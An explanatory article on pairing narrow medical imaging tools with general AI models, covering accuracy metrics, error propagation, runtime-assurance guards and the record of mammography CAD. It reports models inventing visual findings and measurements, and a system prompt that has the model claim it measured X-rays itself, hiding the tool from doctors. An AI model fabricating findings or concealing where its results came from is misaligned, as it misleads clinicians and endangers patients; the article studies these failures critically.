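# Pairing validated narrow tools with general AI models as a safety architecture

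## What the design is and what it is supposed to achieve

In medical AI, a narrow tool is a model or program built and tested for one task, such as outlining the heart on a chest X-ray or scoring the image for pneumonia. A general model is a large language model, or a multimodal model that also accepts images. It handles open-ended requests in ordinary language. Since about 2023, researchers have been joining the two into paired systems, each made up of a general model and the narrow tools it can call. The general model plans the work, sends the perception tasks to the tools and writes an answer from the results. Medical imaging is a natural place to try this because it had narrow tools long before it had language models. *Clinical impact of AI in radiology department management*, a systematic review, dates the first to 1998, when software began marking possible microcalcifications on mammograms.

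### One question, with and without a tool

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether the heart is enlarged. The standard measure is the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest width of the heart divided by the width of the lungs. If the X-ray beam passed from the patient's back to the front (a PA view), the heart counts as enlarged at a ratio of 0.50 or more. The cut-off rises to 0.55 if the beam passed from front to back (an AP view), because that view magnifies the heart.

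*CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) compares three systems' responses to this question on the same X-ray. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, answered from the image that the ratio was about 0.6 and the heart was therefore enlarged. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, gave 0.40 and called the heart normal. Neither answer included anything to help the doctor decide which one to believe. When the user asked to see the measurement, MedGemma replied that it could not modify images, and Gemini explained in words how to calculate the ratio.

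In Lee and colleagues' own system, the general model never receives the X-ray. It reads the question, matches it to one of twelve diagnostic tasks that the tools cover, and decides whether the user wants a measurement or a picture. Then it issues a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software can execute. The tool finds the edges of the heart and lungs, measures their widths in pixels, divides the heart's width by the lungs' and sends back a tool return. Lee and colleagues print a sample return that contains a heart width of 250 pixels, a lung width of 500, a ratio of 0.50, both cut-offs and a description of the method. Other tools return a score, a label, a mask (a region marked out pixel by pixel) or an error message. For the X-ray in question, the ratio was 0.42, and the general model wrote that the heart's size was normal. On request, the system also displayed the X-ray with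 the heart's width marked in red and the lungs' in blue.

The trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls, tool returns and stated reasons behind an answer. A handover is any point where information passes from image to tool, from tool to general model or from general model to reader. Fabrication means stating a finding or result that neither the image nor any tool return supports. It is different from plain error. If a tool misplaces the border of the heart and returns 0.58, a general model that repeats 0.58 has fabricated nothing, but the patient still gets a wrong diagnosis.

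The idea of letting a language model call tools is only a few years old. MRKL, a 2022 design from AI21 Labs, routed requests to specialised modules such as a calculator. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, credits the MRKL style with separating language understanding from the tools through structured interfaces that people can audit. ReAct, also from 2022, prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Toolformer (2023) trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text, and HuggingGPT (2023) used ChatGPT to pick models from a public repository, run them and combine their results. In medicine, ChatCAD (2023) passed the output of image networks to a language model as text, MMedAgent (2024) trained a multimodal model to choose among medical tools, and MedRAX (2025) gave one model control of a set of chest X-ray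 tools. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (2026), general models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated segmentation tools on brain scans. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, counted 557 studies of medical agents published since January 2022, and most of the evidence in them came from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert panels.

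### Verified, validated and cleared

*Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen et al., 2025) sorts tools by purpose. Some fetch knowledge, such as a follow-up guideline. Others take actions, such as booking an appointment. The rest do processing that language models are bad at, including both calculators and networks that segment images. These two deserve very different amounts of trust, even though the general model uses them in the same way, by sending a structured request and receiving a number.

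An engineer can verify a division routine by proving it correct or by checking it exhaustively over the inputs it will receive. Nobody can do that for a network that outlines hearts on X-rays, because nobody has a formal statement of what a heart border looks like in pixels. Developers can instead validate the network by running it on a sample of X-rays with known answers and counting the errors. They then report an accuracy that holds for that population and that task.

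The cardiothoracic ratio needs both kinds of component. Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-X*, describe the chain as landmark detection, then measurement, then comparison with a threshold. The last two steps are arithmetic, but the ratio will still be wrong if the landmarks give the wrong widths. Landmark detection relies on CXAS, a segmentation network. Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its masks on the Indian hospital patients they tested, and that segmentation failures pass directly into the diagnosis.

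Lee and colleagues stress that their tools are deterministic and reproducible. That is useful, but a deterministic tool that misplaces a border will repeat the error every time. Their better evidence is a manual review that supported the tool's extraction in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. This is an excellent result, but it comes from a sample and does not show how the tool performs on children or on someone who has lost a lung. *X-Ragent* (2026) builds one such limit into the software by automatically sorting each image into frontal PA, frontal AP, lateral or not a chest X-ray, and withholding measurements if the input is unsuitable.

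Validation in this field also tends to be less rigorous than the word suggests. Of the 21 imaging studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, 18 were retrospective, one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes.

"Cleared" is a legal status, meaning that a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration permits a product for a stated use, for example flagging suspected blood clots in the lung so that a radiologist reads those scans sooner. Clearance does not show that the same software works for a different use, and a research tool may be well validated without being cleared. Calling the perception tools in a paired system "verified" is therefore too strong. *RadAgents* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray system from Oracle Health AI and Lehigh University, uses the more careful phrase "validated modules" and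 acknowledges in its method description that "No tool is perfect".

### What the accuracy figures mean

Ranjit and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small general model, on 2,175 chest X-rays, of which 1,373 were labeled "enlarged heart" and 802 were not. From the image alone, the model flagged 66% of the X-rays with the label (its sensitivity) and correctly left 63% of the others unflagged (its specificity). With measuring tools, the same model reached a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%.

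F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. It ignores healthy cases correctly called healthy, which can make it badly misleading. When Ranjit and colleagues gave the tool-less model a second picture with the heart and lungs marked out, its F1 rose from 70% to 75%, but its specificity fell sharply to 21%, meaning it called about 637 of the 802 normal hearts enlarged.

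Many narrow tools return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as positive. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. CARE-X, the chest X-ray model that Ranjit and colleagues trained, has an AUC of 0.868 for spotting abnormality. At a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity is 0.943 and its specificity is 0.656; at 0.6, they are 0.855 and 0.813. Raising the threshold leaves the AUC unchanged, but the model misses more abnormal X-rays and wrongly flags fewer normal ones.

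Scores are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases that score 0.7 have the disease. AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the cases are ranked. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but make well-calibrated scores poorly calibrated. Ranjit and colleagues call their predictions well calibrated based on results at those two thresholds, but those results don't establish it. Calibration matters in a paired system because a general model that receives "0.7" as text may well treat it as a 70% chance.

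Screening programmes also track the recall rate, the share of everyone screened whom the readers call back for further tests. (Machine-learning papers use plain "recall" to mean sensitivity, a nuisance for anyone who reads both literatures.)

The 96% above should be treated with caution, because Ranjit and colleagues produced the "true" labels by applying the same thresholds to measurements from the same pipeline. The score therefore measures how faithfully the general model passes on the tool's result, and is little evidence that the tool is right. They also ran a fairer but much smaller test on 122 patients with enlargement confirmed by CT. There the general model detected 79.5% of cases from the image alone, 83.6% with the marked-out anatomy and 94.3% with tools. That looks like a real gain, but all 122 patients were positive, so a system that always answered "enlarged" would have scored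 100%.

Accuracy alone also doesn't measure how people use the output. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an omission error, where a radiologist misses a nodule because the software did not flag it, or a commission error, where the radiologist abandons a correct reading because the software disagreed. In a paired system, the general model receives the tool's output in place of the radiologist, so it can make both kinds of error before any human sees the answer. Two rates measure commission errors. The adoption rate is how often a false result from the tool ends up in the final answer, and the override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool.

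### Three promises

Advocates of paired systems say they will fabricate less, be easier to audit, and have parts that can be validated and replaced one at a time. A system could achieve any one of these goals without achieving the other two.

General models do fabricate visual findings. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of non-existent scans leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A tool should help by giving the general model a measurement to report. Lee and colleagues' results fit this, as Gemini 3 Flash gave complete but unfaithful answers in 55.6% of its turns when working alone and in 0.3% when working through the tools. But the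 reference answers came from the same tool pipeline, so an estimate by eye that differed from the tool's could count as a hallucination even if it was more accurate. Gemini also still fabricated some results when it had the tools. In one case it requested a picture when the user wanted a measurement, then gave numbers and units that the evidence it had retrieved did not support.

Training can also reduce unsupported answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that cut the rate of ungrounded answers to blank or mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, though it also caused some refusals on good images. A fair test of whether tools reduce unsupported statements would count those statements with and without tools, using a reference made without the tools, and would include a general model trained to decline.

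Auditing depends on the trace. *RadAgents* logs its segmentations, measurements, retrieved comparison cases and rationales so that a reviewer can look for the step that failed. The records of which tool ran and what it returned are better evidence than the rationales, because software generates those records while the general model writes the rationales. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between visual reasoning written without any image and reasoning written with one.

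Who sees the trace also matters. Lee and colleagues prompt the general model to speak as if it had examined and measured the X-ray itself, and forbid it to imply that the information came from anywhere else. The user can still ask for the marked-up image, but a doctor who reads only the prose would not know that a tool was involved. To test whether the trace helps reviewers locate errors, one could give them wrong answers, some with the trace and some without, and count how many errors they locate in each group.

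Replaceable parts would let a hospital validate each tool for its own task and swap out a bad one without changing the rest. *RadAgents* keeps workflows, skills and tools separate for this reason. This is sound software engineering, but there is reason to doubt that the accuracy of the parts predicts the accuracy of the whole. When Lee and colleagues kept their tools fixed and changed the general model, the share of conversations that succeeded at every turn fell from 73% with Gemini 3 Flash to 21% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The share of single answers that were faithful fell less, from 99.7% to 93.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the core capability is "largely preserved" across model sizes, which is a generous reading. Validating a tool also can't prevent a general model from using it on the wrong patient. In the brain-scan study, one arrangement of agents led Gemini 3.1 Pro to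 pick the wrong segmentation tool, particularly for tumour patients who had already had surgery, and 21 segmentation errors followed.

### The rival proposal: one generalist model

Some radiologists think that hospitals should not be combining separate AI tools. In September 2025, Siddhant Dogra, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues argued in *Radiology* for "generalist radiology AI", a single model that supports the whole reading, from detection to the finished report. Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar (2024), in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, had defined such a model as one that can take on new tasks, described in plain language, without retraining, accept and produce several kinds of data, and explain its outputs in medical terms.

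The group objects to narrow tools partly because of their cost. Some vendors charge up to $100,000 for one product, according to Radiology Business' *Experts push for new generalist radiology AI models*, and a hospital would need many products to match one radiologist. The group warns that at some point hiring another radiologist would be cheaper. It also objects on clinical grounds that narrow tools still leave a radiologist to review and edit every examination. According to Carey in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*, the group instead wants a model that describes many findings in detail, words a normal report to suit the reason for the scan, compares the scan with earlier ones, takes account of the patient's characteristics and makes recommendations that reflect its uncertainty. The group also expects a generalist to cope better with data drift, the gradual change in scanners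 and patients that makes a tool less accurate, because it can adapt from a handful of examples.

Much of this is an argument against making the radiologist combine the output of twenty disconnected products. A paired system addresses that problem, since the general model combines the outputs and can also read the patient's history. It does not address the complaint about cost, because somebody still has to license, validate and monitor every tool.

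The main question is whether one model can match the narrow tools at seeing and measuring. Dogra and colleagues cite MedVersa, a generalist model that they say outperforms specialised ones. The results of Ranjit and colleagues give evidence for both sides. CARE-X, trained on about five million chest X-ray samples, reached an F1 of 87% on heart enlargement from the image alone. The Qwen model without this training scored 70%, but it reached 96% with tools, on a test whose answers in effect came from those tools. If specialised training continues to close that gap, the argument from accuracy weakens. The case for separate tools will then have to rest on auditing and replacement, because a single model has no separate measuring step to inspect and no part to swap out.

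## Where errors can enter between the tool and the answer

About seven steps lead from a scan to the written answer. The general model picks an image, picks a tool and sets the tool's arguments, which are inputs such as a location or a threshold. The tool runs on that patient's image, and its score becomes a label. The model then weighs the label against other evidence and writes the answer. Most of these steps can go wrong even when the tool works as tested. In *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate the whole workflow as well as each tool. Relatively few of the 200-odd publications they reviewed measured whether the model chose the right tool, used the right parameters or noticed a failure.

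### From the image to the written answer

*MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) provides many of the clearest examples. In this benchmark, general models operate standard medical viewing software on complete scans while a program logs every action. In one case, the model had to compare a patient's brain tumour at weeks 112 and 152. An MRI examination contains several series of images, each of which brings out different tissue, and the model planned to use the contrast-enhanced series (CT1). It correctly asked the software to align the later scan with the earlier one, but the software applied the alignment for FLAIR, a different series, and the viewer showed two FLAIR scans. The model did not check. It described "registered CT1 volumes" that were not on the screen and called the disease stable when the correct label was complete response. The record of which series the pixels came from had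 been lost. A mask or a measurement looks much the same whichever series produced it, so later steps are unlikely to reveal the error.

General models also choose the wrong tool, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with brain-tumour patients who had already had surgery. If a tool's description is only "segments brain tumours", the model has no information that the developers tested it only on patients before surgery. A subtler mistake is to make several tool calls that are each reasonable but together answer the wrong question. In another tumour comparison from *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench*, the model aligned scans across the two dates, as the task required, but also aligned different series from the same date, which did not show how the tumour had changed. When the experimenters ran one alignment task ten times with identical inputs, the model completed the expected sequence of steps in only three runs.

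The model specifies a location in the arguments it passes to a tool, and the tool cannot detect when that location is wrong. In a lung case, the model picked a point on a CT slice, converted it to coordinates and passed them to VISTA3D, a segmentation network. The point was about 21 cm from the tumour, on the other side of the chest. VISTA3D returned a mask around it, and the model reported the centre of that mask as the tumour's position. The model got four of the five questions about this patient wrong. For example, it reported that the cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes when it had.

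A wrong parameter value in a tool call is hard for a model to recover from. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, inserted mistakes into models' tool calls and counted how often the models still finished the task. Calling the wrong tool barely lowered the largest Qwen2.5 model's completion rate, but a wrong parameter value cut it from 62.7% to 49.7%. This is probably because the wrong tool tends to return something visibly useless, while a wrong value returns a plausible answer to a different question. These models are now old, and even among them GPT-4o lost only about two percentage points from either mistake. But most of the models tested in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) still made value errors consistently.

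Errors can also enter when a tool is used on patients or scans unlike those it was tested on. According to Ye and colleagues, older image-analysis methods depended heavily on the scanner's settings and on the spacing of the measured points, and deep networks trained on one dataset did not necessarily transfer to another hospital. A tool for measuring lung nodules might do well on CT slices 1 mm thick and badly on slices 5 mm thick, where a small nodule blurs into the tissue around it. Unless the developers built in a check, the tool will return a number such as "6 mm" in both cases, with no indication of the population on which they tested it. To address a similar problem in self-driving cars and drones, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each learned component return its units, coordinates, uncertainty,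 source and conditions of validity along with the result, and return "unknown" when those conditions fail.

Turning a score into a label discards information about uncertainty. With CARE-X's threshold set at 0.5, chest X-rays that score 0.51 and 0.99 both get the label "abnormal", and a general model that receives only the label cannot distinguish the borderline X-ray from the obvious one.

The general model must then weigh the tool's output against its other evidence. In the lung case above, VISTA3D's first mask, made before the model picked its own point, was centred within 2 mm of the tumour's centre, but the model discarded it. The later mask seemed to confirm the model's wrong point only because it was generated from that point. A reviewer who saw just the final mask would take it for independent evidence.

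Models can get this step right. In one scenario from *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), the experimenters altered an outside hospital's report so that it called a mass "most likely adenoma", a benign tumour. The models opened the report in 11 of 12 runs and never adopted its classification. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to tool outputs, because an outside report is plainly somebody's opinion and a tool's output looks more like a measurement.

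Writing up the results can also add unsupported precision. In another *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* case, the model drew rough boxes on the screen around a brain tumour, converted them to coordinates and reported diameters in millimetres, along with a change in tumour size. It had no validated tumour boundary and had followed no measurement procedure. According to Ye and colleagues, a good report has to preserve location, side of the body, extent, uncertainty, relevant negative findings and comparison with earlier scans. People also lose some of this information. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 checked 638 radiology reports and flagged 12.5% for mismatches between or within the findings and the summary. These flags are not confirmed errors, but they suggest that mistakes were already entering during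 the write-up before general models arrived.

### How accurate the tool has to be

A short formula combines these errors. Let u be the general model's accuracy without the tool, r the share of cases in which it calls the tool, and t the tool's accuracy. Let k be the accuracy of the final answer when the tool is right, and o its accuracy when the tool is wrong. The accuracy of the paired system is then

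A = (1 − r)u + r[t·k + (1 − t)·o]

The term (1 − r)u covers the cases where the model makes no call. The bracket covers the rest, split by whether the tool is right. The tool helps if A is greater than u. Subtracting u from both sides leaves r[t·k + (1 − t)·o − u] > 0, so r drops out as long as the model calls the tool at all. Solving for t, with k greater than o, gives the break-even accuracy:

t* = (u − o)/(k − o)

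Suppose that the model alone is right 75% of the time and that it always calls the tool. Suppose also that the final answer is right 97% of the time when the tool is right and 30% of the time when the tool is wrong. The system is then less accurate than the model alone if the tool's accuracy is below t* = (0.75 − 0.30)/(0.97 − 0.30) = 0.45/0.67, or about 67%.

Now suppose the tool is 90% accurate. A comes to 0.873 + 0.030 = 0.903, far better than the model alone but hardly above the tool alone. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool is right in 900, and the general model spoils 27 of them. The tool is wrong in the other 100, and the model rescues 30. All that planning and weighing gains three cases. With a better tool the balance turns negative: at t = 0.95, A is only about 0.937. In this example, any tool more accurate than about 0.91 would do better if software simply copied its result into the answer.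 (Somebody still has to read the doctor's question and write the report, so this is no argument for removing the general model. It is an argument for not letting it change the number.)

People show a similar pattern. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a human-factors study, reports that people with a highly reliable aid do better than people without one, but worse than if they had relied on it completely. When the aid's reliability falls below about 75%, people may keep relying on it even though they would do better to ignore it.

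k is often well below 1, even though the model may seem only to have to repeat a correct result. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models a calculator, which is about as close to a verified tool as one can get, for maths word problems with large numbers. Llama 3.2 gained 10 correct answers and lost 219 that it had got right without the calculator. The calculator's arithmetic was presumably correct, but the model still had to work out what to calculate and how to use the result. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) calls the loss in performance from the calling procedure itself the "tool-use tax". When it tested models on questions with added distracting material, plain step-by-step reasoning beat every realistic arrangement with tools.

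The same thing happens with medical images. *MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on six sets of medical image questions. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 55% without tools and 44% with tools it had not been trained to use. Lu and colleagues then trained a model of similar size to use the tools, and it scored 19 to 24 points higher than comparable models that had the tools but not the training. So k and o depend on the general model as well as the tool, and developers can improve them.

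The value of o depends largely on the override rate. When the tool is wrong, the model would have been right unaided in a share u of cases, and it keeps its answer in a share (1 − override rate) of those. If the cases it gets wrong unaided stay wrong, then

o ≈ u(1 − override rate)

For a yes-or-no question that assumption is reasonable, because a wrong model and a wrong tool have given the same answer and nothing prompts the model to reconsider. In the worked example, o = 0.30 and u = 0.75 imply an override rate of 60%. With u and k held fixed, the override rate makes a large difference:

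| Override rate | o | Break-even t* | A with a 90% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.933 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.903 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.873 |

In practice k would not stay fixed, since a model that doubts more false returns will probably doubt more true ones too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) measures the override rate by falsifying a tool's findings and scoring only the cases that the model had already answered correctly. Using such a rate in the formula could overstate o, because experimenters falsify results on easy and hard cases alike, while real tools probably fail more often on hard ones, where the general model is also weaker. If the model's unaided accuracy on the tool's real failures were 50% instead of 75%, o would fall to 0.20 and A to 0.893, slightly worse than the tool alone.

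The formula also counts only final answers, and a tool can improve those while making the evidence for them worse. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* scores each answer alone and then again with credit only if the model also supplied correct evidence, such as the right place in the scan. Segmentation tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for naming the type of brain tumour from 73% to 79%, but its score with evidence fell from 73% to 66%. VISTA3D, which can segment a scan in a single call, worked better, raising the same model's success in locating the tumour on lung scans from 21% to 48%. Easier auditing is one of the arguments for pairing models with tools, so the score with evidence arguably matters more.

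### What a positive result is worth

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the effect of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 is used to screen 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 people who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who don't, so only 90 of the 1,080 positive results, or one in twelve, are true. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, nine in ten positive results would be true.

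The tool is 90% accurate in both places, and its output doesn't show which one a patient comes from. A general model given "positive" and "this tool is 90% accurate" could easily treat a one-in-twelve chance of disease as nine in ten. To do better, it needs information on how common the disease is among similar patients, which the image can't provide.

Test sets can make this worse because they often contain a far higher share of diseased patients than a clinic would see. In the heart-enlargement test described earlier, 63% of the X-rays had the label. The small Qwen model reached 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity using tools, so about 96% of its positive results in that test would be correct. If only 5% of patients had an enlarged heart, about 42% of its positive results would be correct.

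### Seven steps in a row

Small error rates at each handover add up. If each of the seven handovers succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and the answer is right only when all seven succeed, the system is right about 81% of the time (0.97⁷).

One unusual patient can cause errors at several handovers, so in practice the errors are not independent. If someone has had part of a lung removed, the model might choose the wrong tool, the tool might draw the wrong border and the software might attach the wrong label. When errors are concentrated in the same few patients, more of the other patients have none. If each of the seven steps failed on 3% of patients, the system would be right 97% of the time when every step failed on the same patients, and 79% of the time when no two steps failed on the same patient.

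The true figure could be below 79% if the 97% figures are too high. That could happen if developers tested each step on clean inputs, with a human choosing the series and placing the point. In the working system, each step gets its input from the step before, so a slightly misplaced point or imperfect mask may make the next step less accurate than it was in testing. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe how mistakes in intermediate steps can propagate and accumulate in this way in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*.

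Shared causes of error do the most harm when one tool is supposed to check another. Two tools that each fail on 3% of patients would both fail on only about one patient in 1,100 if their failures were independent. If they fail on the same patients, the joint failure rate is 3%, and the tools may well agree every time. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. According to Foo's seminar slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, no method can ensure that the faults in different versions are independent, and there is no reliable way to quantify the impact if they aren't. Two chest X-ray tools trained on the same public images have much the same problem.

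### Supplying facts or standing guard

In the paired systems described so far, the trusted part supplies facts and a less trusted part produces the final answer. Control engineers often let the trusted part override the less trusted one instead. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a simple, verified controller takes over if the machine is about to leave the range in which that controller can keep it safe.

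Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A verified routine then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a person took the fast program's place.

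Aircraft use the same principle. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747, and the main controller is supposed to stay within the range of flight that the backup can handle. In an automatic ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the proof that the backup controller is safe with checks made while the system runs. They proved that their design prevents collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

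Assurance carries over to the whole system in these cases because the guard acts last. The engineers prove that an unsafe command never reaches the aircraft, however badly the complex controller behaves. Zheng and colleagues describe this design as separating capability from authority. A paired system usually gives both to the general model. A segmentation tool's measured accuracy applies to an intermediate value, which the general model can still discard, attach to the wrong scan or reword. Someone therefore has to measure the accuracy of the final answers directly.

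Simplex has requirements that diagnosis meets poorly. Engineers must be able to state the property they care about and check it, as they can when the property is that a list is in order. There is no comparable check that a patient does not have cancer, and a hospital that had a quick, reliable one would have little need for the rest of the system. The monitor also needs accurate information about the world. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes laboratory cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged where they were. Crenshaw's redesign made the camera system report its confidence in each position, so that other components could stop the cars when confidence was low. A tool that returns only a label leaves out this information.

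Radiology can still use guards for narrower properties. Ordinary software could check that every measurement in a report matches a value that a tool returned, and that the report names the same side of the body as the mask. It could send failed reports to a radiologist, who would act as the simple controller. This check would have caught the tumour diameters that the general model worked out from boxes on a screen, since no measuring tool had returned them, but it would have passed the lung tumour coordinates, because VISTA3D did return those.

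## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to today

Breast screening has the longest record in everyday practice of a narrow perception tool supplying information to a general reasoner, in this case a radiologist. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searched each mammogram for signs of cancer, such as specks of calcium or dense masses, and marked the suspicious spots. The radiologist then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) stress that developers designed these tools to help people reading mammograms notice such signs, not to interpret them.

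Computer-aided detection was intended for second-reader use, in which the radiologist reads the mammogram unaided, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders anything overlooked. In first-reader use, the radiologist starts from the marks. The order matters because a cancer missed by the software doesn't affect a careful search the radiologist has already finished.

### Approval and payment

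The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998, based on evidence from test sets. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early studies as laboratory work that measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. In one common design, researchers checked which cancers the software marked and how many radiologists, working without it, had judged those cancers worth acting on. Any cancer that the software marked but the radiologists had passed over counted as a potential gain.

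Radiologists achieve that gain only if they act on the true marks, dismiss the false ones and search as carefully as before. The device's labelling assumed careful searching. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes the labelling's assurance that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" when radiologists use the device as directed.

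Approval alone did little to spread the software. In 2001, US radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. According to Lehman and colleagues, Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid over $20, and the national total was more than $400 million a year. These payments gave clinics a financial reason to buy CAD whether or not it found more cancers.

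### Results in ordinary clinics

In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states (covered at the time in AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). Seven of the facilities had adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the team could compare their results before and after adoption. According to NEJM Clinician, a second Fenton study, in 2011, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which used CAD. Both studies dealt mainly with film. Lehman and colleagues then studied digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists, comparing 495,818 read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

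| Study | Sensitivity, without → with CAD | Specificity | Recalls per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton 2007 (seven adopting facilities) | 80.4% → 84.0% | 90.2% → 87.2% | 10.1 → 13.2 |
| Fenton 2011 (25 adopting facilities) | no change | 91.9% → 91.4% | 8.4 → 8.9 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% → 85.3% | 91.4% → 91.6% | 9.1 → 8.7 |

In the 2007 study, adopting CAD led to about 31 extra recalls and three extra biopsies per 1,000 mammograms. Cancer detection barely changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls for each additional cancer found, a figure that assumes the gain was real.

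Fenton's team estimated the AUC at 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, across all facilities and after adjusting for differences between patients and radiologists. The AUC doesn't change when radiologists simply become quicker to recall women, so if the estimate is right, radiologists using CAD had become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. An accompanying editorial called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

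The larger 2011 study found much less harm, with 0.5 extra recalls per 100 women, but still no benefit. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports that the researchers worried CAD "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality".

The drop in sensitivity from 87.3% to 85.3% in the 2015 study was not statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues did find a significant drop, from 89.6% to 83.3%, among the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between the women. Many of these radiologists used CAD at one site and worked without it at another, and half of them used it for at least 93% of their readings. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about the result but were firmer in questioning why insurers should pay extra for CAD. Imaging Technology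 News (2015) reported that Fenton called for an end to Medicare coverage of CAD in an editorial.

### The case for CAD

CAD specialists disputed these conclusions. The radiologist Robyn Birdwell argued in 2009 that most of the evidence supported CAD, and Robert Nishikawa, Maryellen Giger and others responded to the 2011 study in a letter to a journal. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues expected CAD to become increasingly important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems. According to Lehman and colleagues, the most optimistic defenders believed that CAD raised sensitivity by about 20%.

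The two sides relied on different kinds of study. Levman (2013) reviewed how clinical trials of CAD measured sensitivity. In a sequential-reading study, a radiologist records a decision, looks at the marks and records a second decision about the same woman. This avoids comparing different women at different clinics. But if the radiologist uses the marks only to add recalls, the number of cancers found can't go down, so the study can hardly detect harm. A radiologist who knows marks are coming may also search less carefully the first time, which would make CAD's contribution look larger.

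Observational studies can detect harm, but they do not assign CAD at random. Radiologists may have used it more on difficult mammograms, and facilities that bought it may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. In the 2007 study, all seven facilities that adopted CAD used the same product, which its manufacturer later updated. Inexperience with the software is a less convincing explanation, because excluding the first three months of use in the 2007 study, or each radiologist's first year in the 2015 study, made little difference.

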